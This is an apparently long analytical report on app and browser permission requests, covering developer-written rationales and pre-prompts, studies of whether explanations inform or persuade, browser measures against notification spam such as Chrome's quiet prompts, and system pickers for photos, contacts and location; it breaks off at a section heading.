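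On an iPhone, limiting an app's location access to when the app is in use also stops the reminders about background access. People annoyed by the reminders therefore have a reason to limit access even if they don't mind the tracking, so the fall in background location data doesn't show whether people objected to the tracking or to the reminders. On a Mac, refusing stops the app from recording the screen, so people annoyed by the reminders mostly have a reason to approve.

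A randomized experiment could separate the three effects fairly well. One group would see a reminder with access counts, another would see the same question without them, and a third would see nothing. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the access counts. To distinguish corrections from removals made out of annoyance, the researchers could stop the reminders and ask people a few weeks later whether they wanted to restore the permissions they had removed.

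## Do explanations from the requester inform people or persuade them?

A reminder can show how often a weather app read someone's location, but only the developer can explain why, and the developer also wants the person to agree. An explanation might therefore lead more people to grant permission either by helping them understand the request or by persuading them without improving their understanding.

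Grant rates alone can't show whether explanations inform people or persuade them. To find out, researchers would have to test what people know, or check whether explanations raise grant rates for purposes people like and lower them for purposes they dislike. Most have instead measured grant rates and asked people how well informed they felt.

### Who writes what

In an iPhone permission prompt, Apple writes the question and the buttons, and the developer writes a short text explaining the purpose of the request. *Understanding User Consent Choices*, a doctoral dissertation (Elbitar, 2025), notes that this text is mandatory. Developers can also show a pre-prompt on their own screen before the system's prompt. Android doesn't let developers add text to its permission dialogs, and browsers don't let websites add text to theirs, so any rationale has to appear on the app's own screens or the site's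 own pages.

| Text | Author | What happens if the person declines |
|---|---|---|
| System's prompt | Apple, Google or the browser maker | The system records the refusal and may block further requests |
| Purpose text inside an iPhone prompt | Developer | It has no buttons of its own |
| Pre-prompt | Developer | The system records nothing, so the app can ask again |

The last row explains much of the appeal of pre-prompts, since iPhones block further requests after one refusal and recent Android versions after two. If someone taps "Not now" on a weather app's own screen, the app can show that screen again the next day. It can then show the system's prompt only to people who have already agreed on the app's screen.

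This also helps users somewhat, because they can put off a decision without having to find the setting later. But it gets around the platforms' limits on repeated requests.

### What developers tell people

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, studied the purpose text that developers could then choose to add to iPhone permission prompts. In about 4,000 iOS apps, only 19% of permission requests included this text, according to a summary by Cao and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also surveyed smartphone users online and found them significantly more likely to approve requests that included an explanation.

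The experiment found no significant link between what the explanation said and how often people approved. This suggests that explanations persuade more than they inform, because people who were using the information should have responded better to a good reason than to an empty one. But Liu, Leng and colleagues caution in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationale Messages* (2018) that the experiment used a single fake app and limited feedback from users. It could easily have missed a real difference.

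Liu and colleagues searched the text files of 83,244 Android apps for rationales and found at least one in 24% of the apps, and in 34% of the most popular ones. Developers explained the camera permission in 26% of the apps that requested it and location in 22%, but contacts in only 11% and the phone permission in 7%. Few Android users in the survey by Shen and colleagues fully understood the contacts and phone permissions, which developers were least likely to explain.

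Many of these rationales added no information to Android's own message, and a significant share gave the wrong purpose. Liu and colleagues read the apps' files without running the apps, so some of the rationales may never have appeared on screen.

For *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues used software to run and explore almost 8,000 popular Android apps. It captured 2,569 permission requests, of which 16% came with a rationale. Only about half of those rationales gave a reason. The rest just said that the app needed the permission, for example to "function properly". So roughly one request in 12 came with a reason. This is a rough estimate, because the software could not get past many login screens and captured mostly requests made when an app started.

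Explanations are much more common in a recent sample from China. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested 600 mainstream apps by hand and found explanations for 85% of 1,031 requests. The difference may be due to the market as much as to the passage of time. Only 70 of the 873 explanations were poorly worded. Of these, 43 were vague, nine used jargon and 18 were manipulative, such as "must authorize for normal use" with no reason given.

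Omissions were far more common. Wang and colleagues recorded which code used each permission and found that 246 explanations (28%) were incomplete. One navigation app's stated reasons for needing location were planning routes and finding nearby vehicles, but an advertising library from ByteDance was also reading the location in the background. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could detect only what the apps did during testing.

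The developers may have been mistaken rather than lying. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* reports that third-party libraries sometimes caused apps to request permissions their developers hadn't expected. An inaccurate explanation has the same effect on users either way, and it may mislead people who read it carefully more than those who ignore it.

### Do people understand more, or only agree more?

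Elbitar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 473 paid online participants each tried interactive mock-ups of four real apps. The mock-ups requested a permission either at launch or when the participant reached the feature that needed it, with or without a rationale that gave a specific purpose. Participants then said whether they would grant the permission.

| | Request at launch | Request at the relevant feature |
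|---|---|---|
| Without a rationale | 74% | about 81% |
| With a rationale | about 89% | 92% |

Elbitar and colleagues report the 74% and 92% grant rates. The other two are calculated from their statistical model, in which a rationale multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.73 and better timing multiplied them by 1.48. By this estimate, adding a rationale at launch raised the grant rate by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as delaying the request until the user reached the relevant feature.

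Participants also rated the purpose of a request as clearer when it came with a rationale. The gain was 0.9 points on a seven-point scale for requests at launch, and about 0.6 points for requests made when they used the relevant feature. The smaller gain makes sense, because someone who has just tapped "find bus stops nearby" has less need of an explanation.

However, the researchers didn't test whether participants had understood the purpose correctly. When asked what a rationale had said, participants answered correctly only 49% of the time. Also, 37% thought the operating system had written it. They may have trusted a developer's claim because they thought it came from Apple or Google.

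The results were much the same among participants who remembered at least one rationale, but this is inconclusive because the same person may have remembered one rationale and ignored another. Comparing rationales that people recalled with those they didn't would be more useful. If the unrecalled ones increased grants just as much, understanding would be a less likely cause.

A later experiment in Elbitar's dissertation varied the wording of rationales. Each of 960 participants saw four rationales for common permissions and decided whether to allow access. The table shows how different additions to the wording affected their answers.

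| Addition to the rationale | Odds of a grant multiplied by | Change in feeling informed (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose instead of a vague one | 1.12 (not significant) | +0.16 |
| A promise that no personal data leaves the phone | 1.43 | +0.24 |
| A reminder that the setting can be changed | 1.28 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| A mention of the privacy policy | 1.07 (not significant) | +0.11 |

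The promise had the largest effect on both measures, although participants could not check it. It would raise a typical participant's chance of granting permission from about 64% to 72%. Naming a specific purpose made people feel somewhat better informed but did not detectably change their choices.

Feeling informed is a poor measure of understanding. The mention of the privacy policy made people feel better informed, even though it told them only that more information was available on a website. Participants also rated themselves about one point higher on this scale when they had granted a permission than when they had refused it, a much bigger difference than any wording made. They may have agreed because they felt informed, but agreeing may also have made them feel that way.

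Participants were less likely to grant a permission when the app used polite wording ("we would like" access) than when they were told that the permission "is needed". Elbitar suspects that the polite wording makes the permission sound optional. If so, it would describe an optional permission more accurately, but fewer people would grant it.

Participants in both experiments were giving access to imaginary apps, so none of their own data was at risk. The experiments are still good evidence that wording and timing can change people's answers, but they don't show that the new answers were better.

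### The refusals that never reached Android

Cao and colleagues recorded real decisions on people's own phones. Participants refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. After the researchers controlled for 11 other factors, including the permission, the country and whether the person had expected the request, an explanation was still associated with roughly half the odds of a refusal.

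But these figures count only answers to Android's own prompt, so they leave out people who declined on a pre-prompt. Suppose 100 people see a weather app's pre-prompt and 25 tap "Not now". The other 75 see Android's prompt, and five refuse. Android records a denial rate of 6.7%, although 30 of the 100 people said no. The pre-prompt could produce this low rate without changing anyone's mind.

Cao and colleagues did not add the 540 refusals on apps' own screens to their figures for explained requests. Doing so changes the result considerably:

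- Android's prompt appeared after 1,804 explanations, and people refused 7.1% of these requests, or about 128.
- Adding the 540 earlier refusals gives 668 refusals.
- Adding the same 540 to the 1,804 requests gives 2,344 requests.
- The refusal rate is then 668 out of 2,344, or roughly 28%.

This is an illustrative calculation, not a corrected result. The 540 refusals come only from messages in English, so the true number may be higher. They may also include people who declined the same pre-prompt several times, or who declined at first and agreed later. Some of the messages came from web pages instead of apps. The software that detected explanations found only 22 of 30 in a test, so some requests in the unexplained group probably had one.

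Still, the comparison doesn't depend on all 540 being valid. If only 177 of them, about a third, were separate refusals of app permissions, the refusal rate for explained requests would match the 15.4% for unexplained ones. Developers may add pre-prompts to the requests they expect people to refuse, so a higher refusal rate for explained requests wouldn't show that explanations put people off. The data can't show whether explanations raised or lowered the total number of refusals.

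### Explanations on websites

The dissertation's study of websites has a similar problem. Elbitar and colleagues from several institutions, including Google, examined about 770,000 pages where Chrome users had seen permission prompts. They found rationales on about 85,000 of them, then compared the designs of some of these rationales with data on how Chrome users had answered the prompts.

Grant rates were highest on pages with conspicuous rationales. Pages that dimmed the background and showed an overlay before or during the browser's prompt, often with an arrow pointing to the prompt, had a grant rate 41 percentage points higher than pages with no rationale. The difference was 33 points for full-screen rationales and 19 points for plain text on the page.

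People did not seem to grant permission mainly because of what they learned from the message. Messages that asked for permission were associated with a grant rate 30 points higher, while those that explained what the permission was for were associated with a rate only 4 points higher, though a message could do both. This comparison may understate the effect of explanations, because sites may be more likely to explain requests whose purpose is less obvious than a video-call site's request for the camera.

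Grant rates were 9 percentage points lower when the site offered an alternative, such as typing an address instead of sharing a location. This is probably good for the people who preferred to type, but a developer who judged the design by its grant rate would want to remove the alternative.

A smaller set of survey responses gives another reason to doubt that more grants mean better decisions. When a site had shown its own dialog before the browser's prompt, Chrome users were more likely to find the request annoying and less likely to find the decision easy. If the dialog had helped them decide, it should have made the decision easier.

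None of these differences proves that a design caused people to agree. Sites chose their own designs, and people may trust some sites more than others. The researchers collected the pages in early 2023 but used answers from the summer of 2024, by which time some sites had probably changed. Elbitar also acknowledges that people who didn't respond to a site's own screen may never have seen Chrome's prompt. The data leaves them out, just as the Android data left out people who tapped "Not now".

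### Apple's rules for pre-prompts

Apple tells developers to include only one button in a pre-prompt and to make clear that the button opens the system's prompt, according to a copy of its design guidelines hosted by Glama. This applies to requests for the camera, microphone, location, contacts, calendar and tracking.

Apple has enforced the rule at least once. In *App Rejected*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes a location pre-prompt with two buttons, "Continue" and "Not Now". Apple rejected the app and asked the developer to remove "Not Now", because people "should always proceed to the permission request after the message". One case doesn't show how consistently Apple enforces the rule.

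People who aren't ready to decide are worse off under the rule, since they now have to answer a prompt whose refusal is harder to undo. But the rule seems better than the alternative, because a person who doesn't want to share their location can refuse once and not be asked again, and the system records the refusal.

Apple's prompt asking permission for an app to track people across other companies' apps and websites is a good test of these rules, because tracking mostly benefits advertisers. ConductAtlas' *AppTrackingTransparency Consent Requirement*, a summary of Apple's policy, says apps must ask before tracking and may not offer fewer features to people who decline. Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use* tells developers to explain in the purpose text what the data will be used for.

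Developers can follow this advice and still mention only the benefits. When the prompt appeared in a test version of iOS in late 2020, the purpose given in the NBA's app was "a better and personalized ad experience", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Privacy-Focused Tracking Prompt Appearing for iOS 14 Users* (2020). This text explains what the data is for, but someone could read it without realizing that other companies might be involved, which is stated in Apple's part of the prompt.

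A pre-prompt gives developers more room to persuade. Lazyweb's *Tracking permission* describes one from the language-learning app Babbel. The screen offers personalized content and customized offers, and tells people about choosing "Allow Tracking" on the next screen. Its main button, "Continue", leads to Apple's prompt. Requiring a single button prevents developers from filtering out refusals, but they can still recommend an answer. Mohamed and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that some apps confused users with misleading, vague or incentivizing language in their tracking requests.

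### Making explanations more honest

Banning explanations would stop requesters from using them to persuade people, but people would then have to guess why a permission is needed, and they might refuse a reasonable request. For example, a flashlight app might need the camera permission to switch on the phone's flash. One accurate sentence explaining this could prevent a mistaken refusal without pressuring anyone.

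An honest explanation should also lead to some refusals. If a flashlight app discloses that it uses location to sell advertising, many people will reasonably say no. A developer who cares only about getting permission would consider the explanation a failure, even though it informed people.

A better experiment would therefore show some participants accurate explanations of requests whose purpose most people welcome, and others equally accurate explanations of requests whose purpose most people dislike. If explanations mainly inform, people should grant the first kind of request more often and the second kind less often. If explanations mainly persuade, people should grant both kinds more often. The experiments by Elbitar and colleagues could not test this because they mostly used purposes that served the user, such as finding bus stops or scanning documents.

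Platforms could also make it clearer who wrote the explanation. Elbitar and colleagues suggest putting the app's name in front of the developer's text, which might help the 37% who thought the operating system had written it. This would be easy on an iPhone, where Apple controls the dialog, but harder on Android, where the developer designs the whole screen.

Labeling a claim doesn't make it true, so someone also has to check it. Wang and colleagues built a tool that compares explanations with what an app's code does and suggests better wording. In a test with 30 people, 84.6% preferred the new versions, though that preference doesn't show that they understood the new versions better. Such a tool can catch an advertising library that reads someone's location, but it can check only what happens on the phone.

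Elbitar suggests that developers could build explanations from approved phrases, which would make the explanations easier to compare and verify. An app store should then check most strictly the promise that no personal data leaves the phone. That promise increased grants more than any other addition in the wording experiment, so a dishonest developer would gain the most from making it falsely.

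## Why did notification requests become spam, and what did browsers do?

Many websites asked every visitor for permission to send notifications as soon as the page loaded, without explaining why. Browser makers responded by restricting these requests and later by withdrawing permissions people had already granted.

### Why sites asked on arrival

Web notifications can reach people after they have closed the site. Apple described how these notifications work in a 2025 talk. The site installs a service worker, a script that the browser can run in the background. The browser then creates a subscription, which includes an address where the site's server can send messages for that browser. When a message arrives, the service worker displays the notification.

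Permission to send notifications is a standing grant, and it can be more useful to a site than most other permissions. A news site gains little from knowing the location of someone who never returns, but notifications may bring that person back every day.

Websites had little to lose by asking every visitor for permission to send notifications. In one month when Firefox 63 was current, its maker, Mozilla, counted 1.45 billion notification prompts, of which people accepted 23.66 million, or 1.6%. At that rate, a site that asks 100,000 visitors gains 1,600 subscribers and interrupts 98,400 people who don't subscribe. Sites could also keep asking, because Firefox's default button was "Not Now", which let a site prompt again whenever the person opened it in a new tab.

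Some sites may have lost more visitors to notification prompts than they realized. According to Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019), almost 19% of prompts in a test version of Firefox caused people to leave the site immediately. But Mozilla doesn't compare this figure with pages that had no prompt, and people leave many pages quickly anyway.

Scammers wanted the permission too. Microsoft (2023) describes a site that sent dozens of fake warnings within minutes to sell software. Other sites withheld their content until people allowed notifications. Google reported in *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (Chromium Blog, 2020) that a small number of abusive sites produced a large percentage of notification requests.

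### Requiring a click or key press

Users of the Firefox test version accepted fewer than 3% of about 18 million notification requests in a month, but about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone, so they weren't simply refusing every prompt. Mozilla suspected that many sites asked for notifications before visitors had time to decide whether they wanted them.

In April 2019, Mozilla tried rejecting notification requests in Nightly, an early test version of Firefox, unless they followed a click or key press. For the first two weeks, users saw no sign of the rejected requests. For the next two, an animated icon in the address bar let them open the prompt.

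Mozilla also recorded how a random 0.1% of users of the ordinary version answered prompts. They accepted about 1% of notification requests, refused 48% and left the rest unanswered. Few requests followed a click or key press, but users accepted these much more often. When a site asked for the first time this way, existing users accepted 24% of requests and new users accepted 56%. On Nightly, with the rule in force, people accepted 52% of first requests.

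The rule removed most of the requests people would have refused, and someone who has just clicked "Notify me about replies" is likely to say yes, so these rates don't mean that the rule made people want more notifications. Mozilla's post doesn't report how the total number of acceptances changed, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people missed notifications they wanted.

Firefox has applied the rule in its ordinary version since Firefox 72, and it shows a small icon in place of each rejected prompt. Safari has a similar rule, and Apple's *Sending web push notifications in web apps and browsers* tells developers to request the subscription immediately after a click or tap. When Safari 12.1 introduced its rule in 2019, a developer complained on WebKit Bugzilla that requests made too early caused an error instead of leaving an icon for people to click.

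The rule works better against careless sites than against dishonest ones. A scammer can request permission when someone clicks a fake play button, because the browser checks only that the person clicked, not why.

### Limiting repeated requests

Chrome already limited how often a site could repeat a permission request. In *Intent to Implement And Ship* (2017), the Chromium engineer Dominick Ng proposed that after someone closed a site's prompt three times without answering, the site should have to wait a week before asking for that permission again. Each further dismissal would start another wait. Microsoft (2021) described a stricter rule in Edge, which blocks a site's notifications after someone dismisses three requests in a row or ignores four in a row.

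Firefox 70 replaced "Not Now" with "Never", so one refusal permanently hides the site's prompt. Mozilla justified this by noting that about 85% of acceptances came from people who had never clicked "Not Now" on that site. The other 15% came from people who had clicked it before accepting, and the new button makes it harder for people like them to change their minds.

These limits count answers separately for each site, so someone who visits 50 new sites in a month can still see 50 prompts, even if they refuse every one.

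### Chrome's quieter prompt

Chrome instead made some prompts less prominent. *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy et al., 2021) describes the design and two large studies by Google. On desktop, the quiet prompt was a crossed-out bell in the address bar. On Android, it was a small bar reading "Notifications blocked". People could ignore either one, or click it to allow notifications.

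The researchers first examined more than 800 million responses to full prompts, from over 300 million copies of Chrome. People granted 10% of requests on desktop and 21% on Android. They also refused far more often on Android, probably because the prompt there blocked the page until they answered, while desktop users could keep reading. Google is now removing this difference with an Android prompt in Chrome 155 that doesn't block the page and disappears if the person does nothing (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026, *Lighter notification prompts on Android*).

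In a week-long test in September 2019, Google gave some users of Chrome's Beta version only quiet prompts. The grant rate fell by 79% with an animated bell on desktop and by 93% with a static one. On Android, three designs reduced it by 81% to 98%. Making a prompt quiet therefore changes how users respond to it. Some of the lost grants may have been careless taps, but it's hard to believe that all of them were.

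Google therefore chose to use quiet prompts selectively, in two situations:

- **People who usually refuse.** Chrome switched to quiet prompts after someone had refused three requests in a row, on any sites, within 28 days. This applied to 28% of Android users and 14% of desktop users.
- **Sites that people usually refuse.** Chrome used quiet prompts on sites whose refusal rate was above 49% and among the highest 5%, counting only people who clicked "Allow" or "Block".

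The second measure can differ greatly from an ordinary denial rate. Suppose 1,000 people see a site's prompt, and 100 allow notifications, 150 block them and 750 do neither. The ordinary denial rate is 15%, but Google's measure is 60%. About 30% of visitors to a listed site still saw the full prompt, so that the site could get off the list if their answers improved.

In March 2020, Google tested both rules together on more than 40 million copies of the ordinary version of Chrome. Half could show quiet prompts when a rule applied, and the other half showed only full prompts. The table gives the average for each person's requests.

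| Response | Desktop, full prompts only | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, full prompts only | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Refused | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

On Android, that is roughly 18 fewer refusals and one fewer grant for every 100 requests. This looks like a good trade, since most people who would have refused no longer had to do anything, but the researchers didn't ask anyone whether they had wanted the notifications.

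Websites also lost more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts the effect on grant rates at less than 5%, but the average website's grant rate on Android fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of 9%. This average gives each site equal weight, however few visitors it has, while the table gives each person equal weight.

Microsoft's experience with Edge shows why it matters which sites get quiet prompts. In July 2020, Microsoft made them the default on every site (*Reducing distractions with quiet notification requests*, 2020). Complaints about unwanted notifications mostly stopped, but acceptances also fell on popular sites where people had often said yes, and some users said they couldn't find how to turn on notifications for their favorite sites. By February 2021, Microsoft was scoring each site by how its visitors answered and showing quiet prompts only on sites with poor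 scores.

### Predicting who will refuse

Google's list of unpopular sites covered only 1% of notification prompts on Android and 3% on desktop. Its rule about three refusals, once triggered, made every later notification prompt quiet, even if the site was useful. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that replaced that rule.

The model predicted whether someone would grant a request, based on their recent answers to full prompts, the number of such prompts they had seen, and whether they had clicked or typed just before the request. Chrome used it only for people who had seen at least four full prompts in the past 28 days. If the model predicted that a grant was very unlikely, Chrome showed a quiet prompt.

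Quiet prompts didn't count towards the four, so someone who saw only quiet ones would eventually get full prompts again. Without this rule, a person who refused a few requests in their first week might never see another full prompt.

In June 2023, Chrome consulted the model for 43% of notification requests on desktop and made 96% of those quiet. People granted 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers report as a precision of 99%. This figure overstates the model's precision, because people can't grant a quiet prompt they don't notice, and each unnoticed prompt counts as a correct prediction that the person wouldn't grant it.

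The researchers trained the model so that at most about 5% of the people it selected would have accepted a full prompt. If the true share was close to 5%, roughly four in five of those acceptances disappeared, similar to the 79% drop in the Beta test.

They also surveyed about 13,100 people who had just received a quiet prompt for notifications or location. Just over half said they hadn't noticed it before the survey appeared. The researchers considered this encouraging, because a prompt that people don't notice doesn't interrupt them. But 25% of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, and only 40% chose a useful first step for doing so. About a third of the people who had received the ordinary quiet prompt were at least moderately likely to allow the request but didn't know how.

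Saying yes in a survey is easy, so the share of people who wanted to allow the request is probably below 25%, though above the 1% who actually did. Only 1.3% of people accepted the survey invitation, so those who took part may be unusual. Still, the survey is good evidence that a quiet request can leave someone who wants notifications without them.

About 84% of respondents still found Chrome's quiet prompts at least moderately helpful, although the question had just told them that Chrome was acting on their own past choices or on what most people do. Roughly a quarter felt at least moderately uneasy, most often because they wanted more control. The researchers planned to change the label from "Notifications blocked" to "Use notifications?" so that people would realize they could still decide.

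The 2023 model also didn't consider which site was asking. A person who had refused requests from several news sites might get only a quiet prompt from a messaging site, where notifications are much more useful. Newer versions can take the site into account, according to Chromium's *Permissions Prediction Service*, a technical description of Chrome's code. For people who have turned on the setting "Make searches and browsing better", models on the device can use the page's text and an image of the page to score how relevant the request is. Chrome sends this score and the site's address, but not the page's content, to Google's server, which makes the final prediction.

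### Withdrawing permissions from ignored sites

Quiet prompts don't affect permissions that people have already granted. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would remove notification permission from sites that send many notifications to people who rarely interact with them (Agarwal, in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*). Chrome notifies people of each removal, and they can restore the permission or turn the feature off. Installed web apps are exempt.

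Google reports that people interact with less than 1% of all notifications. In its tests, removing permissions greatly reduced the number of notifications but changed total clicks little, and sites that sent fewer notifications received more clicks than before. Google published no exact figures for the test results.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of value. Someone may read a storm warning in a notification and dismiss it without clicking. The rule applies only to sites that also send many notifications, which protects a service that sends two warnings a year, but perhaps not one that sends useful headlines all day.

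Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) report in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that by August 2026, Google's measures had reduced notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day that year. They don't say how many remain or how much each measure contributed. The measures include removing permissions from groups of sites that coordinate abuse, and a button on Android that lets people unsubscribe from a site with one tap. Android Authority reported that Google had earlier credited this button with a 30% reduction on supported Pixel phones.

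### The cost to legitimate sites

PushPushGo, which sells notification services to websites, reports that these removals have noticeably reduced subscriber numbers at many sites. It has an interest in the matter and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since the feature removes subscribers. The loss matters less if those people were ignoring the site anyway.

Blocking a request that someone has just asked to see is harder to defend. In 2022, the web developer Colli complained that a mobile version of Chrome was doing this on a site that followed the recommended practices. A visitor clicked "Allow" on the site's pre-prompt, but Chrome blocked notifications without showing its own prompt. Colli wanted web standards to require browsers to show the prompt after any explicit click.

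That would help honest sites, but it would also help a scammer with a fake play button. It might be better to show the full prompt after a click unless the browser has evidence that the site is abusive. A person's refusals on other sites are weak evidence that they would refuse a prompt they have just chosen to open.

Browser makers also decide which sites count as disruptive, and the sites can't see all of the criteria. Google does publish sites' acceptance rates, and when it began penalizing abusive sites in 2020, it promised registered owners at least 30 days' notice and a chance to request a review. These safeguards matter because Google now limits disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute. At that rate, a site with a million subscribers would need almost 17 hours to send all of them one breaking-news alert. Google considers, among other factors, how often a site shows permission prompts,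 so a site that asks every visitor on arrival can now find it harder to reach the people who said yes.

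## Can a person's own selection replace the question?

A click on a site's own button is weak evidence of what the person wanted, because the site can make the button look like something else, such as a play button. A platform gets better evidence when it draws the control itself. If the system shows people their photos and gives the app only the ones they pick, they have already decided what the app may have, so a separate question would add nothing.

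### Which permissions need a question

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How To Ask For Permission*, criticized platforms for asking about every permission in the same way. At the time, Android listed 124 permissions at installation, while iOS showed runtime prompts for two. The researchers suggested that designers go through five questions for each permission:

1. Can the person easily undo the action? If so, the system should grant the permission automatically.
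2. Would abuse be merely annoying? If so, the system should again grant it automatically.
3. Does the person usually start the action? If so, the platform should provide a trusted control, meaning a button or picker that only the platform can draw.
4. Can the person alter the action, for example by choosing some photos instead of all of them? If so, a trusted control is again the best option.
5. Must the app be able to act later, without immediate approval? If so, the permission belongs on an install-time list. Otherwise, the system should show a runtime prompt.

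An app could set an alarm without asking, because anyone can delete an unwanted alarm. One that goes off at 3 a.m. wakes people before they can delete it, but that is only an annoyance, so the second question also leads to an automatic grant. For automatic grants, the researchers would also show people which app made a change, so they know which one to uninstall.

Nobody can take back a private photo once an app has uploaded it. But a person who attaches a photo starts the action and can choose the photo, so the system should show a picker.

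Reading text messages is harder to classify. An app that scans incoming messages for fraud has to work even when nobody is using the phone, so it belongs on the scheme's install-time list. An app that imports old messages once, during setup, could use a picker or a prompt. The right mechanism depends on the use, so a platform may have to split a broad permission to classify it sensibly.

The fifth question is outdated. Phones now show a runtime prompt for background location and store the answer as a standing grant, so advance approval no longer requires a list that most people ignore.

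Felt and colleagues applied the scheme to 83 smartphone permissions, using a survey of 3,115 people to identify the minor risks. They concluded that the system could grant 55% automatically and use trusted controls for 23%. Another 16% needed runtime prompts, and 6% had to go on an install-time list.

These percentages alone don't show how many prompts people would see, because apps might mostly request the permissions that need one. The researchers therefore checked the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and found that they would show an average of 0.25 runtime prompts each, or five in total. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and nobody used the proposed system.

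### How a click can count as approval

In the same year, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control*, worked out how to make trusted controls secure and built a prototype. An app reserves a space on its screen, and the operating system draws a camera button there. When the person clicks the button, the input goes to a system component that controls the camera, not to the app. The component takes one picture and immediately gives it to the app. The app can't save the approval and take another picture later, when the camera is pointing at something else.

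For a longer task such as navigation, the person clicks once to start access and again to stop it. The system also has to defend its buttons against dishonest apps:

| What an app might try | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Draw a fake camera button | Nothing, because a fake button gives the app no access |
| Change the button's appearance or cover part of its label | Keeps the app from altering the button, and disables it if any part is hidden |
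| Make the button appear just as the person is about to click | Activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds |
| Click the button itself | Accepts only input from a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen |
| Show the button inside an advertisement, so that it seems to belong to the surrounding page | Disables buttons in embedded content unless the surrounding page allows them |

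An app can still give a genuine button a false meaning. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that a game could use location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe. They rightly argue that ordinary prompts are open to similar tricks, but a prompt at least interrupts the game.

The researchers examined 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Their design would have prevented 36 of the 44 Chrome flaws and 25 of the 26 Firefox flaws that involved access to people's data and devices. This is a good result for the problem they were trying to solve, but these 70 flaws were only about a ninth of the total.

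They also surveyed 139 people, over 40% of whom wrongly believed that an app could read the clipboard only when they pasted something. In another survey of 186 people, most thought an app couldn't use a resource such as the camera before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it shouldn't be able to. Respondents were less strict about location. Both samples were mostly male, but the results suggest that the design has the advantage of making the system work as many people already think it does.

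Finally, the researchers looked at how 100 popular Android apps used sensitive resources. Of the 143 uses they found, 62% directly followed something the person did. They concluded that only five apps needed permanent access. That conclusion may be slightly optimistic, because they couldn't determine the purpose of 14% of the uses, and another 8% served purposes such as advertising, which developers might not consider optional.

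### Two ways to share a few photos

Apple had offered a photo picker for years before iOS 14, but most apps that used photos still asked for access to the whole library, "just because they can", according to mackuba.eu (2020). Felt and colleagues had warned about this. Android developers could send text messages through a trusted control or request permission to send them directly, and they often chose the permission. A platform that offers both options therefore needs to give developers a reason to choose the narrower one.

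In 2020, iOS 14 added a new answer to the photo permission prompt and a better picker, which lets people search their library and select several photos at once. Apple said that an app needs no permission to open the picker and receives only the photos and videos the person selects. The picker runs outside the app's process, so the person can browse the whole library without exposing it to the app.

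The new answer, "Select Photos", works even in apps that don't use the picker. The app still shows its own gallery, but with only the items the person selected. According to Apple, the app can also read some metadata, such as whether the person marked a photo as a favorite.

Android's history is similar. XDA Developers reported that many apps didn't use Android's optional photo picker, so Google added an option to select individual items to the permission dialog in Android 14. Google explains that an app can read items chosen in the picker until the app stops or the phone restarts, but can keep access longer for tasks such as a large upload. Google's *Embedded photo picker* describes a newer version that appears inside the app. The system still draws it, and the app gains or loses access to each photo as the person selects or deselects it.

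Google's developer guide *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos* describes the dialog option that lets people choose which photos and videos an app can access. Access to the selected items "expires eventually", and if the developer hasn't adapted the app, that access works like a one-time grant. Apps that already had full access keep it when a phone is upgraded to Android 14, so the people who most need the new option may never see it.

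### Contacts and location

Developers sometimes have a good reason to avoid a picker. According to the developer-tools company Capawesome, an app that let someone pick a whole contact before Android 17 received the display name but no phone number or email address. The app could ask the person to pick a phone number instead, but Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* notes that only the new Android 17 picker can request several kinds of detail at once. An app that wanted both a friend's phone number and email address therefore had a reason to request the whole address book.

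Google's *Android Contact Picker* describes how Android 17 replaces the permission question with a person's own selection of contacts. The app specifies which details it needs, such as phone numbers, and a mandatory notice lists them. The person then selects up to 50 contacts by default, or up to 100 if the app raises the limit. The app receives only the requested details of those contacts.

Google calls this access temporary and deletes the shared data from the system after about a day. But it tells developers to save the details immediately, so the time limit does little to protect the numbers themselves, though it does protect later changes to a contact. Android Authority found user-facing text in a pre-release version, according to which an app wouldn't see updates to a contact someone had shared with it.

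Approximate location also narrows a grant, by giving the app a general area instead of an exact position. Android lets people choose it when an app requests their location, and iPhones have a Precise Location switch for each app. Google's *Minimum Scope*, a guide to its location rules, says an approximate location is enough for regional weather, local news or finding the three nearest branches of a bank. The weather app from earlier sections therefore rarely needs an exact position, but with a standing grant it could still track someone from city to city.

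Android 17 has a location button for tasks that need an exact position once, such as tagging a photo. Pressing it gives the app a precise location for that session, and only while the app is on the screen.

| Control | What the app or website receives |
|---|---|
| Photo picker, iPhone and Android | The chosen photos and videos |
| Photo selection in the permission prompt, iPhone and Android | Access to the chosen items through the app's own gallery |
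| Contact picker, Android 17 | The requested details of the chosen contacts |
| Approximate location, iPhone and Android | A general area, for as long as the location grant lasts |
| Location button, Android 17 | The exact position until the session ends |
| Location button, Chrome 144 and later | The position after a click, or continuous updates if the site requests them |
| Camera and microphone button, Chrome 151 and later | Live video and sound |

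### Buttons and pickers in the browser

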